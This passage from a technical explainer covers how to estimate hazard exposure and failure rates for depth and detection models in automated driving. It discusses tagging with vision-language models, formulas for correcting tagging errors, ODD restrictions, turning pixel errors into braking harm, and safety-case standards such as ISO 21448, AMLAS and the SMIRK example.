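If the exposure is completely unknown, the tester can report the highest failure rate in the sweep, which isn't always at the greatest severity because error can rise and then fall. The overall failure rate can't exceed this value, so if it is acceptable, the tester doesn't need to know the exposure. This bound assumes that failure rates are no higher in real conditions than in rendered ones, and that real conditions stay within the tested range.

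For many hazards this bound is too pessimistic to be useful, and in the fog example it would be 60%. An upper limit on exposure can tighten it. If weather records show dense fog for at most 0.5% of the hours in a region, fog contributes at most 0.5% × 60% = 0.3 percentage points. The tester can also work backwards from a target contribution. For the contribution to stay below 0.05 percentage points, dense fog must make up less than about 0.08% of driving. However, weather records count hours, and people may drive more or less in fog than at other times, while for glass doors there are no comparable records at all.

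Another option is to estimate exposure by labeling a small random sample of images from the intended environment. Each label needs only the hazard and its severity, not the true depth, so this takes much less work than building a benchmark. If 12 of 1,000 random images show the hazard, the exposure is about 1.2%, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.6% to 2.1%. If none do, the upper limit is about 0.3%.

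These intervals assume independent images. A thousand consecutive video frames from one foggy morning provide little more information than one frame, so the sample should cover many days and routes. Sampling rare hazards also takes a lot of work. If a hazard appears in one image in 10,000, a person would have to look at about 30,000 to find three examples.

### Tagging images automatically

Vision-language models could make it practical to label large samples. The tester supplies an image and a list of tags, and the model returns the ones that apply.

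Yoo, Huang and colleagues tested this in *Autonomous Driving Research Requires a Community-Driven Data Paradigm* (2026) on Seeing Through Fog, a set of real driving images from northern Europe with a weather label for each frame. They used 100 frames for each combination of weather and time of day. The table shows how often the open model Qwen3-VL-8B gave the right tag. "Fog" counted as correct for both light and dense fog.

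| Weather | Day | Night |
|---|---|---|
| Snow | 89% | 90% |
| Dense fog | 96% | 65% |
| Light fog | 56% | 9% |
| Clear | 75% | 21% |

Two other models recognised light fog at night in only 4% and 5% of frames. Because accuracy depends strongly on severity, the tagged images are a biased sample. Suppose a night-time collection contains 1,000 frames of light fog and 100 of dense fog. At the rates in the table, the model would tag 90 of the light-fog frames and 65 of the dense-fog frames. Dense fog would then make up 42% of the tagged fog images but only 9% of the fog images in the collection.

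Some of the errors come from differences in definition. The model tagged 53 of the 200 clear frames as snow, and in 47 of these it also reported a snow-covered road. It may have been describing snow on the ground, while the dataset's label refers to the weather. A tester who renders falling snow should therefore ask the model specifically about falling snow.

*Operating Within the Operational Design Domain* (Ünal, Dierend et al., 2026) tested much finer categories, using ten images for each of 232 concepts, including road markings, signs, weather and conditions such as poorly legible signs. Gemini 2.5 Pro found the main concept in 73% of images, GPT-4o in 72%, Llama 4 Maverick in 67% and Molmo-72B in 45%.

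The wording of the request had a large effect. GPT-4o found only 40% of the concepts when it received them as one long list. Splitting the task among five "experts", each with its own list and step-by-step instructions, raised this to 73%. Asking the model to check its own answers lowered it to 36%.

Ünal and colleagues consider 73% too low for a vehicle that has to recognise unsuitable conditions by itself, but good enough for offline work with human oversight. Their images mostly show daytime scenes and were chosen to depict each concept clearly, so ordinary footage may be harder. They also labelled only one concept per image, so they couldn't count false tags. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

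Whole-image tags help estimate exposure but don't show which pixels are hazardous. Vision-language models seem weaker at locating those pixels. In *AutoVDC*, Vasa, Ramadwar and colleagues (2025) used these models to check suspicious labels in the driving datasets KITTI and nuImages. Without extra training, the models were good at spotting errors of meaning, such as a wrong category, but poor at judging whether a label was in the right place.

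### Correcting for tagging errors

A tester can correct an exposure estimate by checking a sample of the tags by hand. If r is the share of hazardous images that the tagger finds and f is the share of harmless images that it tags by mistake, then

true share = (tagged share − f)/(r − f)

Suppose f is 3% and the model tags 4% of all images as foggy. If r is 96%, the rate for dense fog by day, the true share is about 1.1%. If r is 9%, the rate for light fog at night, it is about 17%. The second estimate is practically useless because it would drop by eight percentage points if the tagged share were 3.5% instead of 4%, while the first would drop by only half a point. No correction can produce a reliable estimate when the model hardly distinguishes fog from clear air.

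Tagging errors also distort failure rates. When some of the images tagged "glass" contain no glass, the measured failure rate on glass moves towards the rate for everything else. Gannamaneni, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions*, correct for this. They tag images with CLIP, a network that matches pictures to text descriptions, and check 60 samples per attribute by hand. In simplified notation, their estimate of the true failure rate on the hazard is

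F = (p₀F₁ − (1 − p₁)F₀)/(p₁ + p₀ − 1)

F₁ and F₀ are the failure rates on tagged and untagged images, p₁ is the share of tagged images that contain the hazard, and p₀ is the share of untagged images that don't.

For example, suppose a depth model fails on 34% of images tagged "glass" and 4% of the others, and that 80% of the tagged images and 95% of the untagged ones are labelled correctly. The corrected failure rate on glass is (0.95 × 34% − 0.2 × 4%)/0.75 = 42%. But if the 80% is estimated from 60 hand-checked images, the true value could easily be 70% or 90%, which would change the corrected failure rate to about 48% or 38%.

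Gannamaneni and colleagues tested the correction on CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits that already has human labels. They used an image classifier that should have recognised a person in every picture. It failed on 69% of the pictures of women wearing hats. The estimate from the uncorrected tags was 38%, and the correction raised it to 61%. For people with hats and no beard, the corrected estimate was too high, at 69% compared with a true rate of 51%. The team argues that overestimating an error is safer than underestimating it.

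The simplified formula assumes that the tagger's mistakes are unrelated to the failures of the model under test, but the team found that this isn't always true. Glass is a likely exception, because both may miss a very clean pane. If a tagger finds 60% of the panes, and a depth model fails on 30% of those but on 80% of the panes the tagger missed, the true failure rate is 0.6 × 30% + 0.4 × 80% = 50%. A tester who checked only the correctly tagged panes would report 30%. Checking some untagged images by hand is therefore as important as checking the tagged ones.

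The team then searched for groups of pedestrians that published driving models do badly on. For a Faster R-CNN detector on the driving dataset BDD100K, the worst of the top five groups made up 14% of the pedestrians and had an estimated failure rate of 22%, compared with about 6% overall. Occlusion, skin colour and clothing colour recurred in the results for this detector and for a segmentation model tested on Cityscapes. These are correlations, and dark clothing may be a problem mainly because many of the images were taken at night. A rendered sweep that changes only the clothing could test that explanation.

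This search can find weaknesses only along the dimensions somebody has listed. Other methods group failures by visual similarity without a list, so they might reveal an unexpected hazard. In the CelebA test, three such methods found groups with high failure rates, but it was hard to tell what the pictures in each group had in common. One method put 64% of the failures into a single group, which gives a developer little idea of what to fix.

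### Restricting use and detecting hazards on the road

Developers can reduce the exposure instead of measuring it. If a depth model fails in dense fog, they can exclude dense fog from the ODD. Ünal and colleagues explain that an automated vehicle should then refuse to start in such conditions or, if it meets them on the way, begin a safe fallback such as a controlled stop. Operators should leave roads with permanently unsuitable conditions out of the network. Some authorities, including Germany's, require vehicles to stay within their ODD.

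A sweep can help to set the limit. If error starts to rise at a visibility of 80 m, the developers might exclude anything below 120 m to allow for differences between rendered and real fog. This works only if the vehicle can measure the hazard's severity. Visibility in metres is a practical limit, but a material roughness of 0.2 isn't, because a car can't measure the roughness of a shop window.

A vehicle can still encounter a condition that has been excluded on paper. If a detector recognises 73% of dense fog, 27% of the original exposure remains. In the fog table, the contribution of dense fog would fall from 0.060% to about 0.016%. The real reduction would probably be smaller, because the detector may fail on the same camera images as the depth model. A separate sensor for visibility would reduce this overlap.

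A detector for a rare hazard can also produce mostly false alarms. Suppose dense fog affects 100 of 100,000 trips, and the detector recognises it on 90 of them but also gives a false alarm on 1% of the clear trips. That makes 999 false alarms, about 92% of all alarms. Ünal and colleagues point out that an unnecessary fallback in dense traffic is itself a safety hazard. In a second test, on street scenes from the Mapillary Vistas dataset, Gemini 2.5 Pro found 97.7% of the labelled elements, but only 71% of its detections were correct. GPT-4o found 92.2% of the elements, and 82% of its detections were correct. The team preferred GPT-4o because a smaller share of its detections were false.

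A system can also respond to uncertainty without stopping. *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Ryan Conmy and colleagues, 2022) analyses an underwater robot that uses a camera to find its dock. The proposed safeguards include keeping the largest safe distance whenever the robot is uncertain, and adding acoustic guidance in case the camera's data fail to arrive. Safeguards like these make a perception error less likely to end in a collision, so the same model failure rate causes less harm.

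### From pixel error to harm

All the failure rates above depend on what counts as a failure. In a stereo benchmark, a failure is a disparity error of more than 3 pixels, but most such errors don't endanger anyone. Molloy and McDermid explain that a vehicle's decision-making software treats the perception system's output as the truth because it has nothing else to check that output against. An error becomes dangerous when it leads the software to an unsafe decision, for example by making an area that contains an obstacle look drivable. The risk then depends on how likely the situation is and how serious the harm would be. Car makers normally also consider how well people could control the situation.

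A car travelling at 50 km/h that takes half a second to react and then brakes at 7 m/s² needs about 20.7 m to stop. If its depth model places an obstacle in the lane 5 m too far away, the car starts to react when the obstacle is only 15.7 m ahead, and hits it at about 30 km/h. A 5 m error on the wall of a building 60 m away, well off the road, has no effect on the car's braking.

The bad-pixel rate partly reflects this difference. With the stereo camera from the earlier examples, the error is 5.8 pixels on the obstacle and only 0.5 on the wall, so only the obstacle counts as wrong. But a garden wall beside the lane, 15.7 m away, would count just as much as the obstacle in front of the car. A tester can address this by scoring the area in the vehicle's path separately. Reporting overestimates and underestimates of distance separately also helps, since only overestimates delay braking.

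A pedestrian's size in the image is a poor indicator of danger. Gannamaneni and colleagues left out pedestrians who covered few pixels, partly because they tend to be farther away and so less urgent. They acknowledge that a pedestrian can also look small because something partly hides them. For example, a child stepping out from behind a parked car may cover only a few pixels but be very close. Filtering by distance is safer, and a renderer provides the exact distance.

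An assessor should count encounters with an obstacle rather than individual images, because a model's mistakes can persist from one image to the next. At ten images per second, a single wrong depth map may do little harm if the next one is right. If a model misjudged an obstacle in 10% of images independently, it would make ten mistakes in a row only once in ten billion sequences. But a model that misses a glass barrier in one image will probably miss it in the next, since the barrier is still glass. In the extreme case, the model misses the same 10% of barriers in every image, and one encounter in ten goes wrong.

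A more useful definition of failure for the formula might be that the model overestimates the distance to an obstacle in the vehicle's path by at least 2 m for at least half a second. To measure this, the tester has to render short drives towards the hazard instead of single images.

### Where a sweep fits in the safety standards

Developers present the evidence for a system's safety in a safety case, a structured argument that the system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular environment. For cars, the long-established standard ISO 26262 covers malfunctions, such as a broken sensor. But a depth model can miss a clean window even when every part works as designed. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers such cases under the name "safety of the intended functionality".

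Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022), in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, summarise the process in the version that was then in preparation:

1. Specify what the system should do and analyse the risks.
2. For each unacceptable risk, look for triggering conditions, which are circumstances that could set off the hazardous behaviour.
3. If the system's expected response to them isn't acceptable, change the system or its requirements.
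4. Verify that the system copes with the known hazardous scenarios.
5. Look for unknown hazardous scenarios, and estimate how likely the system is to meet one.

Sweeps are most useful in steps 2 and 4. A severity curve can show how reflective a surface has to be before the model fails, which is more precise than listing "reflective surface" as a triggering condition. Sweeps contribute much less to step 5. A search over combinations of factors may find a scenario nobody had considered, but the hazard list is never complete, and rendering can't provide the exposure data needed to estimate how likely a scenario is.

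ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) deals specifically with artificial intelligence in road vehicles. Gannamaneni and colleagues list it among the documents that emphasize complete, high-quality data, usually in relation to an operational design domain (ODD). Rendered images can fill in hazard severities missing from a test set, but they can't show that the whole set has the same mix of conditions as real driving.

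Neither the process in ISO 21448 nor a list of data requirements tells a developer exactly what evidence to collect for a neural network. AMLAS, a method from the University of York, goes further. It divides the work into six stages and produces 34 pieces of evidence. Sweeps could contribute to most of the stages:

| AMLAS stage | Main task | Possible use of a sweep |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | Define the learned component's role in the system's safety | None directly |
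| 2. Requirements | Set safety requirements for the component | Choose the severities it must handle |
| 3. Data | Prepare development, internal test and verification data | Supply severities that photographs lack |
| 4. Learning | Train the model and test it internally | Compare candidate models |
| 5. Verification | Test it on data that had no influence on training | Measure severity curves on reserved scenes |
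| 6. Deployment | Integrate the model and test the whole system | Choose conditions for driving tests |

The rule in stage 5 is easy to break. If developers add glass doors to the training data because the model failed on them in a sweep, that sweep has influenced the training, so the final verification needs new glass doors in new rooms.

The safety case must also justify the use of rendered images. Agreement with a small real sample isn't enough, so Zhao and colleagues would combine it with evidence that the simulator's physical models are appropriate and that its developers worked carefully. For a sweep, this evidence could include checks of the depth output for glass, the results of rendering the base scene twice, and a comparison with photographs at two or more severity levels.

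### SMIRK, a safety case built on synthetic images

Complete safety cases for learned components are rarely public. Borg and colleagues, a team from Swedish research institutes and companies, published one for SMIRK, an emergency braking system that stops a simulated car for pedestrians. They released the software and the safety case under an open-source licence.

SMIRK detects pedestrians with the object detector YOLO, trained on images from a simulator. Its developers worked through all six AMLAS stages, and the safety case became large even though they deliberately kept the ODD very small. SMIRK also checks at run time for inputs that differ too much from its training data, which is one way to detect unsuitable conditions without naming each hazard in advance.

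Borg and colleagues describe choosing between candidate models as a safety decision in its own right. Developers rank the candidates with a formula that combines several measures of performance. The more weight the formula gives to missed pedestrians relative to false alarms, the fewer people the chosen model will tend to miss, but the more often it will tend to brake unnecessarily. They advise the whole project team to agree on this trade-off.

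They also warn that synthetic training data are particularly limited as a source of negative examples, which are images without a pedestrian, where the car shouldn't brake. A simulator can show only the objects that someone has modelled, while a real street contains posters of people, shop-window dummies and many other things that a network might mistake for a pedestrian. A low false-alarm rate in the simulator is therefore weak evidence of a low rate on a real street.

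SMIRK runs only in the simulator, so its safety case doesn't have to show that results from synthetic images carry over to real ones. To use the same argument for a real car, someone would have to test the detector on photographs and find out how often the car would meet each condition in traffic.
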